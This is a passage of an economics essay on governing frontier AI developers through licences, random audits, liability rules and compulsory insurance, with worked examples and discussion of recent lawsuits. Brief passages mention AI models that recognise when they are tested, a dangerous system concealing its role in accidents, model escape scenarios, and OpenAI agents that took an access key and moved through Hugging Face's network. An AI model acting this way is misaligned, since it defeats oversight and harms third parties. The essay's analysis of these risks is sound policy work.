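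Singh and colleagues report three experiments, including a simulation with three possible outcomes in which the regulator prohibited the distributions (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). The provider mixed them evenly, which made every outcome equally likely. A regulator that tested the evidence against each prohibited distribution separately granted the provider a profitable licence, but one that tested it against all their mixtures did not.

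Another experiment used photographs of birds. In the training data, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model trained in the usual way often classifies birds by the background. The regulator treated reliance on the background as non-compliant. A second model, trained to improve on the group of images where it performed worst, counted as compliant. The fee was 15 and the licence was capped at 250. After the regulator had used 300 samples to set up its test, the compliant model's licence grew to the cap, while the other model never recovered its fee. The difference came mainly from hard images, such as waterbirds on land.

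The last experiment tested fairness, measured by the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Its results are harder to interpret because the stated limit on the gap is 0.6, yet the discussion calls a provider with a gap of 0.5 "borderline non-compliant". Compliant providers began to enter at a gap of 0.45, which suggests the licence deterred some providers near the limit.

These experiments assume that providers enter whenever it is profitable, so they test only the statistics and not how firms behave. The theorem also assumes that test results reflect real use, which is doubtful for a model that recognises tests. Finally, the licences only affect who enters the market. A dangerous developer stays out instead of paying 100, which may be what a regulator wants for a new system but is little help with one already in use.

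### Random audits and fines

Suppose an audit can reveal the state but is too expensive to carry out every time. A developer that reports D pays 100. One that reports S faces an audit with probability β and pays a fine F if the audit shows that its system is dangerous. A dangerous developer then reports honestly if

β × F ≥ 100.

If the regulator audits 20 per cent of the developers that report S, the fine must be at least 500. If each audit costs 5, the regulator spends an average of 1 per report of S, and safe developers pay nothing. If the court can collect only 200, the regulator must audit half of the developers that report S. If audits also miss 40 per cent of dangerous systems, it must audit 83 per cent of these developers. If audits miss more than half of dangerous systems, even auditing every developer that reports S is not enough.

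A regulator never needs to audit a developer that reports D, because nobody gains by falsely admitting to danger. Similarly, in Robert Townsend's 1979 model of lending, the lender checks the borrower's accounts only after a default. *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification* (Ball and Pekkarinen, 2026) extends this work to sales of assets such as patent licences, where the buyer later reports its income and pays a royalty. In the auction that earns the seller most, the royalty rises in proportion to reported income up to a cap, and the seller audits the buyer only if the buyer claims to owe less than the cap. The cap is higher when audits are cheaper. A regulator could likewise charge developers more when they report more severe danger, up to a maximum, and audit only those that claim to owe less than the maximum.

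Inspections can also enforce care when they reveal nothing about the state. In Fallah and Jordan's *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), a firm decides whether to spend κ on safety. If it does not, harm follows with probability α. The firm receives a payment T unless harm occurs or an inspection, which has probability β, finds that it skipped the precautions. It therefore takes them if

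T − κ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − β)T.

With T = 100, κ = 20 and α = 1 per cent, the risk of harm costs a careless firm only 1 on average, so without inspections it skips precautions and saves 20. An inspection probability of about 19 per cent is enough to make it take them. Fallah and Jordan prove that if harm is rare enough (α below κ divided by the largest expected return from the firm's work), no contract that pays the firm a share of the return can make it take precautions without inspections.

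As the cost of safety (κ) rises, the best contract in the model pays the firm more, and with more money at stake, fewer inspections may be enough. When inspectors are scarce, the best plan may be to ignore many of the firms that are costly to inspect, even if the firms are otherwise identical. This gives a developer a reason to make itself hard to inspect, so the regulator should also penalise obstruction.

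### Who audits, and what an audit duty proves

An audit is usually a report by a firm with its own interests. Suppose a proper audit costs the auditor 1 and one system in ten is dangerous. An auditor that skips the work and writes "safe" is wrong one time in ten. If the regulator repeats one audit in ten, it catches only 1 per cent of skipped audits, so the penalty for a wrong report must be at least 100 to deter skipping. The regulator could instead secretly assign systems with known faults. If these made up a tenth of the auditor's assignments, a penalty of 10 would be enough, though it may be hard to disguise a planted AI model from specialists.

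Preventing bribery requires larger penalties. A dangerous developer saves 100 if it gets a clean report. If one audit in ten is repeated, the fines for the developer and the auditor must total at least 1,000. The developer would have to pay most of this, because auditing firms tend to be much smaller than the largest AI companies.

Ball and Pekkarinen point out that it does not matter who formally pays for an audit if everyone knows its cost, since other payments can make up the difference. Who chooses the auditor matters more, because an auditor that hopes for repeat business will want to please whoever hires it. A regulator could charge developers for audits and still assign the auditors itself.

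The regulator must also keep auditing. If the fines deter all lying, audits of developers that report S will never find a false report, and a regulator short of money may be tempted to stop. Ball and Pekkarinen assume that the seller can commit to its auditing plan, and a law requiring audits is one way to make that commitment. By late 2026, audit requirements had begun to appear in legislation, such as Illinois's SB 315.

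A missing report proves little if audits are voluntary. Making audits compulsory means that a court can see when a report is missing and penalise the developer, so a dangerous developer can no longer pass for a safe one by saying nothing. Developers in effect have to provide evidence of safety before anyone has found evidence of danger.

How much an audit report proves depends on what the auditor must examine. If the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety procedures, the court learns about the developer's care but not about the system's safety state. If the auditor tests the system, the court also learns the test results, which may be wrong. Suppose a safe system gets a clean report 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 40 per cent. The formula for the alarm in the earlier screening scheme then applies to the report as well. To charge a dangerous developer 100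 on average and a safe one nothing, the court must be able to collect about 173 from any developer with a bad report, including the 5 per cent of safe developers that get one by mistake.

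## Liability: payments triggered by harm

An audit report is at best a forecast of what a system will do. Under liability, someone pays after the system has caused harm. A court can often establish that an accident happened and how much damage it did, even if the court cannot tell a safe system (S) from a dangerous one (D).

Suppose an accident causes harm of 500 and the developer has to pay for all of it. The chance of an accident within a year is still 1 per cent in S and 20 per cent in D. The developer's expected payment is 0.01 × 500 = 5 in S and 0.20 × 500 = 100 in D. It depends on the safety state even though the court never learns the state and nobody has to report it.

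Liability avoids several problems with the earlier schemes. The developer and an auditor cannot agree on a false report because there are no reports. The developer does not need to know the state. If it thinks the chance of danger is 30 per cent, it expects to pay 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5 = 33.5. The court only has to measure the harm, so it does not need to know how likely accidents are.

Liability does not implement the original payment rule exactly. Four out of five dangerous developers have no accident during the year and pay nothing, while one safe developer in a hundred pays 500. Safe developers therefore pay 5 on average instead of 0, which seems reasonable because a safe system causes harm of 5 on average.

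The developer now has the right incentives because its expected payment equals the harm it expects to cause. In the earlier example, precautions costing 20 raised the chance of a safe system from 60 to 90 per cent. They reduce expected liability by 28.5, from 43 to 14.5, so the developer takes them. If a launch is worth 60 to the developer, it will launch a system it knows to be safe, for a gain of 55 after expected liability, and hold back one it knows to be dangerous. If it is unsure, it will launch if it thinks the chance of danger is below about 58 per cent.

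### Strict liability and negligence

This example uses strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The table shows the developer's expected payment under each rule if the court always judges care correctly.

| | Safe system | Dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict liability** | 5 | 100 |
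| **Negligence, careful developer** | 0 | 0 |
| **Negligence, careless developer** | 5 | 100 |

Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if its system causes harm and it failed to take precautions. One careful developer in ten still has a dangerous system, and the victims bear its expected harm of 100. But the developer does take the precautions, because they cost 20 and remove an expected liability of 43.

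The court would have difficulty deciding which precautions were reasonable. The usual test compares their cost with the harm they would prevent. Here the precautions cost 20 and prevent harm of 28.5 on average, so skipping them is careless. But that average depends on how often the precautions make a system safe, which the court cannot observe. If it believed that they raised the chance of safety from 60 to only 75 per cent, it would estimate the benefit at about 14 and excuse a developer that skipped them.

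A court also cannot observe some precautions, such as how hard a team looked for signs that its model recognises when it is being tested. Strict liability still gives the developer a reason to take them, because they reduce the damages it expects to pay.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law is also too narrow. If a driver runs someone over in a large SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, checking for standard tests and safeguards but not asking whether it was reasonable to release a poorly understood system at all. A developer that did the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone bypassed its safeguards to run a huge scam, even if its engineers knew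 that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Weil therefore wants courts to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who engage in such an activity are strictly liable for the foreseeable harm that makes it dangerous.

Weil reports that Anthropic proposed a fault-based rule in a letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI. Under this rule, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards and this materially contributed to the catastrophe. The letter opposed detailed safety rules partly because best practices in AI safety are still a subject of original research. Weil agrees that regulators are badly placed to write such rules, but notes that if the research is unfinished, following current best practices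 may not be enough to make a system safe.

One better argument for negligence than the letter's is that strict liability can deter useful launches if the developer pays for all the harm but cannot charge for all the benefits. Suppose a launch is worth 60 to the developer and another 30 to people who pay nothing. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 60 per cent expects to pay 62, so it does not launch, although the total benefit is 90. Weil responds to the general worry about innovation by arguing that liability starts to inhibit a launch only when the expected harm is comparable to the benefits. This is true only if the developer and its customers receive most of those benefits.

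Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would launch in this case. But it would also launch a system it knew to be dangerous, unless the court treated the launch itself as careless. Weil expects courts not to ask whether the launch was careless.

Negligence also gives potential victims more reason to protect themselves than strict liability does. A hospital that expects full compensation for every accident has less reason to check an AI system's advice. However, strict liability can address this by reducing compensation for careless victims.

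### From harm to a claim

For liability to work, someone has to notice the harm and trace it to the system, and a victim has to be able and willing to sue. Suppose people notice 80 per cent of accidents and trace half of those to the developer, and victims sue in half of the traced cases. Only 20 per cent of accidents lead to payment, so the developer expects to pay 1 in S and 20 in D. The precautions would save it 5.7 but cost 20. They are worth taking for the developer only if at least 70 per cent of accidents lead to full payment. The court could multiply damages by five to restore the incentive, but it would then have to collect 2,500 from the developer.

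The problem is even worse if harm from dangerous systems is harder to trace than harm from safe ones. If a dangerous system concealed its role in 95 per cent of the accidents it caused, the chance of a provable accident would be 0.05 × 20 per cent = 1 per cent, the same as for a safe system that concealed nothing. The developer would therefore expect to pay 5 in both states.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, shows how much work it can take to trace harm to its cause. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI was running two models in a test environment with reduced safety restrictions. One of the agents obtained an access key and moved deeper into Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face had to review more than 17,000 actions to understand the attack. Commercial AI tools would not process the code because they could not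 distinguish an investigation from an attack, so the company used an open model on its own computers. The investigation would have been much harder for a hospital or a small shop.

OpenAI has acknowledged its models' role in the break-in, but people still disagree about the cause. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, while some security researchers blamed a misconfigured test environment. Under strict liability, the cause hardly matters, because OpenAI was responsible for both the models and the environment. In a negligence case, the cause could determine whether OpenAI was careless. Delangue asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models did, and those records would also help a court settle the question.

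Other kinds of harm are too indirect for a lawsuit. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its system and so helps other companies catch up with the leading labs. Those labs may then rush out careless products, but someone harmed by one could not plausibly sue the developer that published the details. Weil also thinks no one could sue over AI-generated misinformation or election interference, because no particular person is entitled to bring the claim.

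Even a victim with a strong case may not want to sue. According to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on an interview Delangue gave to CNN, Hugging Face has about 200 employees and neither the resources nor the desire to fight long lawsuits against the largest AI developers. Delangue instead asked OpenAI to provide computing power worth 100 million dollars for work on better defences, and said talks were going well. Without a claim, no court could order this contribution, so it would depend on OpenAI's goodwill and concern for its reputation.

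A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). An order to stop further hacking might prevent harm, but it would not by itself make OpenAI pay for the harm already done.

### The judgment-proof problem

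Now suppose that every accident leads to a successful claim, but the developer has assets of only 50. After an accident that causes harm of 500, it loses the 50 and goes bankrupt. Its expected payment falls to 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 in S and 0.20 × 50 = 10 in D. The difference of 9.5 is the limit derived earlier for any claim that pays at most 50 after an incident.

A developer that cannot pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. The table shows how much the precautions reduce expected liability at different levels of assets.

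| Developer's assets | Expected payment in S | Expected payment in D | Saving from precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **500 or more** | 5 | 100 | 28.5 |
| **351** | 3.5 | 70 | 20 |
| **50** | 0.5 | 10 | 2.85 |

A developer with assets below about 351 skips the precautions, although they cost less than the harm they prevent. With assets of 50, it also launches a system it knows is dangerous. If the launch is worth 60, the developer gains 50 on average, while the victims bear 90 of the expected harm of 100. It also has no reason to limit the damage from an accident, because harm of 100 would bankrupt it just as harm of 500 would.

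A negligence rule may work when the developer has fewer assets. A careless developer has an accident with probability 8.6 per cent and can escape liability altogether by taking the precautions, so assets of about 233 are enough to make them worthwhile. This advantage disappears if victims must also prove that the precautions would have prevented the accident. Precautions reduce the chance of an accident by only 5.7 percentage points, and if a careless developer pays only for those avoidable accidents, it again needs assets of 351.

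Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that limited assets can also make care cheaper. If a developer with assets of 50 spends 20 on precautions, it has only 30 left to lose. With precautions, the chance of an accident is 2.9 per cent, so having 20 less to lose saves the developer 0.029 × 20 = 0.58 on average. This reduces the real cost of the precautions to 19.42, still far more than the 2.85 they save. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites Shavell's observation that the effect matters less when harm is less likely, so it does little to prevent rare catastrophes.

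Trout reports strong evidence for the judgment-proof problem from studies of environmental liability, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling. Boomhower also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

Whether AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the company and the size of the accident. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, considers a liability of 20 billion dollars, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly have paid this amount. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, who could have refused after a disaster. Both companies' revenues have since grown several times over, so they are now less likely to be judgment-proof for a liability of that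 size. Smaller firms can still be judgment-proof even for moderate accidents.

### Liability along the supply chain

AI systems often reach the public through other companies, so liability rules also have to specify which company pays for harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety. The firms then negotiate their access fees, decide how much extra safety training to do, and choose how much to sell.

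In the basic model, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider has some reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because the fees it can negotiate capture only part of the firms' gains. The firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over its competitors.

Tsoy then considers making the provider liable too. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, nobody's safety investment or profit changes. The provider charges higher access fees, which the firms can afford because they now pay less for accidents.

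New liability does change safety investment, but in either direction. Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit sold as

a + b / N^β,

where N is the provider's and the firm's combined safety investment and β measures how quickly that investment reduces accidents. The part of the cost that more safety training cannot remove is included in a, while b determines the part that it can. New liability for the provider adds similar costs, with a_p and b_p in place of a and b. If w is the cost of running the model and the most that any customer would pay is 1, safety investment generally rises and falls with

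(1 − a − a_p − w) × (b + b_p).

The new liability increases the second factor because safety training now prevents more costs. But it reduces the first factor because each sale is less profitable and firms sell less. Suppose that 1 − a − w is 0.5 and b is 0.05, so the product of the two factors is 0.025 before the change. If a_p is 0.05 and b_p is 0.01, the product rises to 0.45 × 0.06 = 0.027 and safety investment increases. If a_p is 0.10 instead, the product falls to 0.024 and safety investment decreases. New liability therefore works best when developers can prevent most of the accidents it covers.

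These results depend on several assumptions. The firms are identical, and access to the model does not let any of them drive the others out of the market. The provider is paid in proportion to use when it is liable, and negotiates with each firm over safety training as well as the fee. Accidents become rarer with more training data according to a fixed formula, which may be plausible for toxic language or bad advice. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

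The model also assumes that firms know how safe the provider's system is when they negotiate. If they do not, who is liable matters a great deal. Suppose hospitals are liable and put the chance of danger at 10 per cent, so they expect to pay 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 for accidents. They deduct this from what they will pay for the system, whether it is safe or dangerous. If the law makes the provider liable instead, the provider can charge 14.5 more in either state, but expects to pay 5 in S and 100 in D. Compared with when hospitals are liable, the provider is 9.5 better off with a safe system and 85.5 worse off with a dangerous one. Moving liability to the party that knows most about the system therefore makes that party's profit depend on the safety state, even if it passes on the average cost.

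The liable party's ability to pay also matters. If a small firm with assets of 50 is liable, the fees it negotiates will reflect at most its own expected loss of 10 from a dangerous system. A provider with assets of 500 would, if liable, have to take the whole expected harm of 100 into account.

### Liability law in late 2026

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, is the most important change in European law. According to the law firm Wolf Theiss, it brings software under strict product liability for the first time, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, with little room to vary its terms. The law firm Reed Smith reports that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia have adopted it and that twelve other states have prepared draft laws.

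The directive covers AI and makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault, but only for harm caused by a defective product, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explains. The court therefore has to judge whether the product was defective, which is close to judging whether the system was dangerous. It does not have to judge how careful the developer was. If the court could always tell after an accident whether the system was dangerous, the developer would pay nothing in S and 100 on average in D, as the regulator wants.

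An accident alone does not reveal the state. If the prior chance of danger is 10 per cent, an accident raises it to 69 per cent. A court that only had to find danger more likely than not might therefore find a defect after every accident, which would amount to strict liability for all harm. If it required stronger proof, it would need evidence from inside the company.

Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists new rules that help victims, including rights to disclosure and presumptions that a product was defective or caused the harm. If a court presumes a defect when a developer withholds its records, the developer no longer gains by hiding a log of failures. Victims may have other claims under national law, such as breach of warranty or fault.

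A separate summary by Reed Smith adds that companies cannot exclude or limit their liability for software defects by contract. This protects victims, but a provider can still charge its business customers more to cover the expected cost, as in Tsoy's model.

In the United States, people harmed by AI have mostly relied on ordinary tort law, but the limits of liability are shifting. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have refused to protect chatbots under Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Florida has also sued OpenAI.

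In many of the lawsuits, plaintiffs argue that a company designed an unsafe product. This argument succeeded in a social media case in March 2026. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who suffered mental health problems after using Instagram and YouTube as a child. By The Nation's figures, Meta earns that much profit in less than an hour, so the award matters mainly as a precedent. Both companies said they would appeal (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*).

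Harrison Dupré counted more than a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths and other harm linked to ChatGPT. On 16 October 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law announced three more, which accuse OpenAI of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other people's mental health. The group represents the plaintiffs, so its account is one-sided, and the court has not yet decided whether ChatGPT caused the harm.

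Causation is hard to prove in such cases because many things affect a person's mental health, and companies may settle before a court rules on it. IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle claims from families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The Nation adds that the companies did not admit liability or disclose the terms of the two settlements it describes. Companies still pay under a secret settlement, but other developers cannot see the amount, so they learn little about what they would have to pay for similar harm.

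## Insurance: screening, moral hazard and inspection

Under liability, a developer pays only after an accident, and can pay no more than it has left. An insurer collects premiums in advance and pays the victims itself, so it can cover harm that would bankrupt the developer. The regulator wants a dangerous developer to pay more before anyone is hurt, and insurance achieves this if the premium also depends on the safety state.

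But the insurer cannot see the safety state any better than the court can. Suppose that a developer has assets of 1,000 and dislikes risk (logarithmic utility, as before). An accident costs it 500 and happens with probability 1 per cent if its system is safe and 20 per cent if it is dangerous. If one developer in ten is dangerous, full cover for everyone costs the insurer 14.5 per developer on average. A safe developer would pay at most 6.9 for full cover, so it turns down a policy priced at 14.5. Only dangerous developers then buy cover, and the premium rises to 100. Economists call this adverse selection.

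### A menu of deductibles

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) showed that insurers can screen customers by letting them choose between policies with different amounts of cover. The table applies this technique to the developer. The last two columns give the certain loss that each type of developer would find as bad as paying the premium and holding the policy.

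| Policy | Premium | Loss left to the developer | Cost to a safe developer | Cost to a dangerous developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No insurance** | 0 | 500 | 6.9 | 129 |
| **Large deductible** | 0.9 | 410 | 6.2 | 101 |
| **Full cover** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A safe developer chooses the policy with the large deductible, and a dangerous one chooses full cover. The insurer breaks even on both because each premium equals the expected payout, which is 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 for the first policy and 0.20 × 500 = 100 for the second. The deductible separates the two types because a dangerous developer is more likely to have to pay it, which is the single-crossing property again.

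The premiums of 0.9 and 100 nearly match the payment rule's 0 and 100. The insurer collects them before any accident, and the court only has to establish later whether an accident happened. Safe developers bear the cost of the sorting because they carry most of the risk themselves. If they could prove their state, they would get full cover for a premium of 5.

The menu depends on three conditions that may not hold for AI developers. The first is that each developer buys from only one insurer. Otherwise a dangerous developer could buy the cheap policy from five insurers and get cover of 450 for total premiums of 4.5.

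Self-selection also requires the developer to dislike risk, and it reveals least about the largest companies because the deductible worries them less. If a dangerous developer had assets of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the insurer would have to cut the cover in the cheap policy from 90 to about 10 to deter it. A dangerous developer that did not mind risk at all would take any cheap cover, so the insurer could not offer safe developers any cover.

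Finally, for screening to work, the developer must know its state. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 30 per cent would find the large deductible as bad as a certain loss of about 36, so it would choose the same policy as a safe developer. The insurer would then expect to pay out 6 on a policy it sold for 0.9.

### When no separating equilibrium exists

The menu can also break down if dangerous developers are rare. Suppose one developer in 100 is dangerous, so the average chance of an accident is 1.19 per cent. A new insurer could offer cover of 300 for a premium of 3.7, slightly more than the 3.57 it would expect to pay out if both types bought the policy. For a safe developer, this policy is as bad as a certain loss of 5.9, which is better than anything the separating menu can offer it. For a dangerous one, it is as bad as a certain loss of 47, which is also much better than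 what the menu offers, so both types switch.

But the new policy does not last either. Another insurer can offer cover of 200 for 2.1, which safe developers prefer and dangerous ones do not. The safe developers switch, and the insurer that sold them the larger policy now collects 3.7 from each remaining customer and pays out 60 on average. It has to withdraw that policy. The dangerous developers then move to the cheaper one and make it unprofitable too.

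In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, where each insurer offers one policy, no equilibrium exists in such a case. With the numbers used here, this happens if fewer than about 1.6 per cent of developers are dangerous. This is a problem for a regulator, because the market is least able to identify dangerous systems when they are rare.

Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko let customers and insurers in the model choose what to disclose about the policies they have signed, and find that an equilibrium then always exists. Both types buy the same basic policy at the average price, and the high-risk type secretly buys extra cover elsewhere at a price that reflects its own risk. If one developer in 100 is dangerous, both types would buy cover of about 339 for 4, and a dangerous developer would buy the remaining 161 for 32. It would pay 36 in total rather than 100, so premiums would still depend on the state,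 but much less.

### Full cover and the incentive for care

Insurance can also make the developer less careful, a problem called moral hazard. In the running example, an uninsured developer that can pay damages in full spends 20 on precautions because they cut its expected damages from 43 to 14.5. A developer with full cover at a fixed premium skips the precautions because they would save it nothing. An insurer that foresees this charges a premium of 43, although precautions and a premium of 14.5 would together have cost the developer only 34.5.

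The insurer can restore the incentive by leaving at least 351 of the 500 with the developer, the same amount an uninsured developer must have at stake before it takes the precautions. Alternatively, the insurer can check whether the developer took the precautions and charge 14.5 if it did and 43 if it did not.

The separating menu avoids part of this problem if the developer buys its policy after building the system. A safe system then costs the developer about 6 and a dangerous one 100, so precautions that raise the chance of safety by 30 percentage points are worth about 28. But the menu fully covers developers with dangerous systems, whose later care matters most. With full cover, they gain nothing from monitoring their systems more closely or pausing a deployment when something looks wrong, so the insurer can encourage this care only by watching what they do.

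### What the insurer's capital adds

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) works out how much an insurer's money and its inspections each contribute. It is a single-author preprint from September 2026 about professional firms that use AI, such as radiology groups and translation agencies, rather than frontier developers. Once AI writes as well as an expert, clients can no longer judge a firm by its reports. But a competent firm's staff still catch more of the AI's errors than the staff of a firm that only mimics competence. The competent firm can demonstrate this by pledging to pay clients a sum P for any error that its staff miss and the client can prove, because the same pledge would cost a mimic more.

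The firm keeps a share r of the pledge and passes the rest to an insurer. With probability q, the insurer's inspection reveals which kind of firm it is dealing with, and the premium reflects that firm's true risk. Otherwise the insurer charges both kinds the same. Premiums include a loading λ, which is a mark-up over expected claims. The pledge then costs a mimic more than a competent firm by

t × Δρ × P × [r + (1 + λ)(1 − r)q],

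where t is the probability of an AI error that a client could prove if the staff missed it, and Δρ is how much more often a competent firm's staff catch such errors. The cost difference is therefore proportional to the share of the loss that the firm keeps or that the insurer prices after inspection. If the firm passes on the whole pledge and the insurer never inspects, the difference is zero and the pledge reveals nothing.

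A pledge is credible only if someone can pay it. Let W be the firm's own capital and K the insurer's. The firm's share rP cannot exceed W, and the insurer's share (1 − r)P cannot exceed K, so the largest credible pledge is W + K. With that pledge, P multiplied by the bracket comes to

W + (1 + λ)qK,

and Bauer proves that no other split does better. The table gives this maximum for a firm with capital of 1 and a loading of 0.2.

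| | No inspection (q = 0) | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insurer's capital 10** | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| **Insurer's capital 100** | 1 | 61 | 121 |

Without inspection, the insurer's capital does not strengthen the firm's incentive. A firm that insures 90 per cent of its pledge can promise ten times as much, but it bears only a tenth of each payment, so it stands to lose the same amount as it would without insurance.

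The same reasoning applies to an AI developer with assets of 50 that faces damages of 500. Without insurance, it expects to pay only 0.19 × 50 = 9.5 more in the dangerous state than in the safe one. If an insurer covers the other 450 without a loading, victims receive full compensation, but the developer's cost still differs by only 9.5 unless the insurer inspects. If inspection reveals the state half the time, the difference rises to 0.19 × (50 + 0.5 × 450), or about 52. Inspection would have to reveal the state about two-thirds of the time to make the precautions worthwhile. Compulsory insurance therefore solves the compensation part of the judgment-proof problem, but it gives the developer enough incentive to take precautions only if the insurer can tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

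Insurers may prefer not to learn whether the firms they cover are competent. In Bauer's model, an insurer acting alone buys no inspection, however cheap it is. If the insurer charges uninspected firms the average price for their profession, competent firms overpay, and the insurer would lose that extra profit by inspecting them. If it prices firms as competent from the start, inspection costs money and changes nothing. The firm and its clients gain from inspection, so they would have to pay for it, and their contract would have to specify how thorough the inspection must be. Bauer recommends disclosure standards for insurers' inspections to make such contracts possible.

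Bauer's model assumes that inspections are unbiased and that an institution offers each firm a single pledge or none. A separating equilibrium can coexist with one in which nobody makes a pledge, so the result is only partial implementation. The numerical examples are illustrations rather than estimates. In one of them, the best level of inspection for firms, insurer and clients together is only q = 0.08 because inspection is costly. The cancellation at q = 0 does not depend on these limitations, because it is simple arithmetic.

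### When insurers reduce harm

Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about whether insurers act as private regulators. In Trout's framework for deciding when they do, insurance reduces harm overall if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. This can happen only if something already makes companies less careful than they should be, since insurance could hardly improve on perfect incentives.

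Trout finds several such distortions in frontier AI besides limited assets. Companies are racing for market share. Much of the benefit of safety research goes to competitors, and one company's disaster would damage every company's reputation. Founders of technology start-ups tend to be overconfident, and catastrophes are too rare for them to learn from experience. Insurers have more reason than most to think about such events.

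He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people who are not the developer's customers. These people can't influence the developer by refusing to buy an unsafe product, as customers can. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a much smaller accident of this kind.

How hard insurers work at prevention depends on the market. Large policies get more attention, and industry insiders told Trout this is especially true of those with limits above about $100 million. Specialised insurers do better at prevention than general ones. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on the results. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, also have a good record because the owners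 benefit directly from fewer accidents.

The evidence on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance for small, frequent spills sometimes seems to make companies less careful, while insurance for rare, severe ones seems to reduce harm. Trout also cites a study of American drivers in which those who agreed to be monitored by their insurer became 30 per cent safer. These drivers had chosen monitoring and were already safer, so the effect of monitoring on unwilling companies could well be smaller.

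Trout thinks the market will not produce useful catastrophe cover for AI by itself, and proposes making it compulsory. The mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and to named catastrophic risks. Each policy would have a limit of at least about $2 billion and could not exclude harms such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive would add no independent judgement and the largest companies would all use one if allowed.

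Insurers would probably refuse to sell policies this large. Trout's conversations with them suggest that cover would become unavailable somewhere above $500 million, and that even policies of a few hundred million would cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten them with a more expensive pool run by the insurance industry if they don't. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does.

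By contrast, a broad mandate with limits of about $100 million would spread insurers' attention over many small policies. Insurers would have little reason to study the risk in advance and would mostly wait to set premiums based on claims. In Bauer's terms, Trout's narrow mandate is meant to raise the quality of inspection (q) as well as the capital (K).

A mutual that covers the whole industry may prefer standards to stay low, because under a negligence rule courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. Trout acknowledges this and therefore favours strict liability. The mutual's members would also be competitors with trade secrets, and they might agree to inspect one another leniently.

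Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could gain from compulsory insurance. He says the company did not fund the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

### The case against relying on insurers

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the main sceptical case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), which Trout discusses at length. They argue that competition discourages insurers from paying for prevention, because if one insurer pays to make a company safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that company a lower premium the following year. They also argue that a deductible is not regulation by insurance, because it is the part of the loss that nobody has insured. Bauer's formula supports them on this point. Without inspection, only a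 firm's own capital separates competent firms from mimics, and the firm had that capital before it approached an insurer.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the argument to AI in 2025, drawing on cyber insurance. Cyber insurers struggle to judge how secure a company is, so they set premiums largely by its size and sector. Attackers also change their methods quickly, which makes past claims a poor guide. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as difficult. A developer whose premium was set by size and sector would pay the same in the safe state as in the dangerous one.

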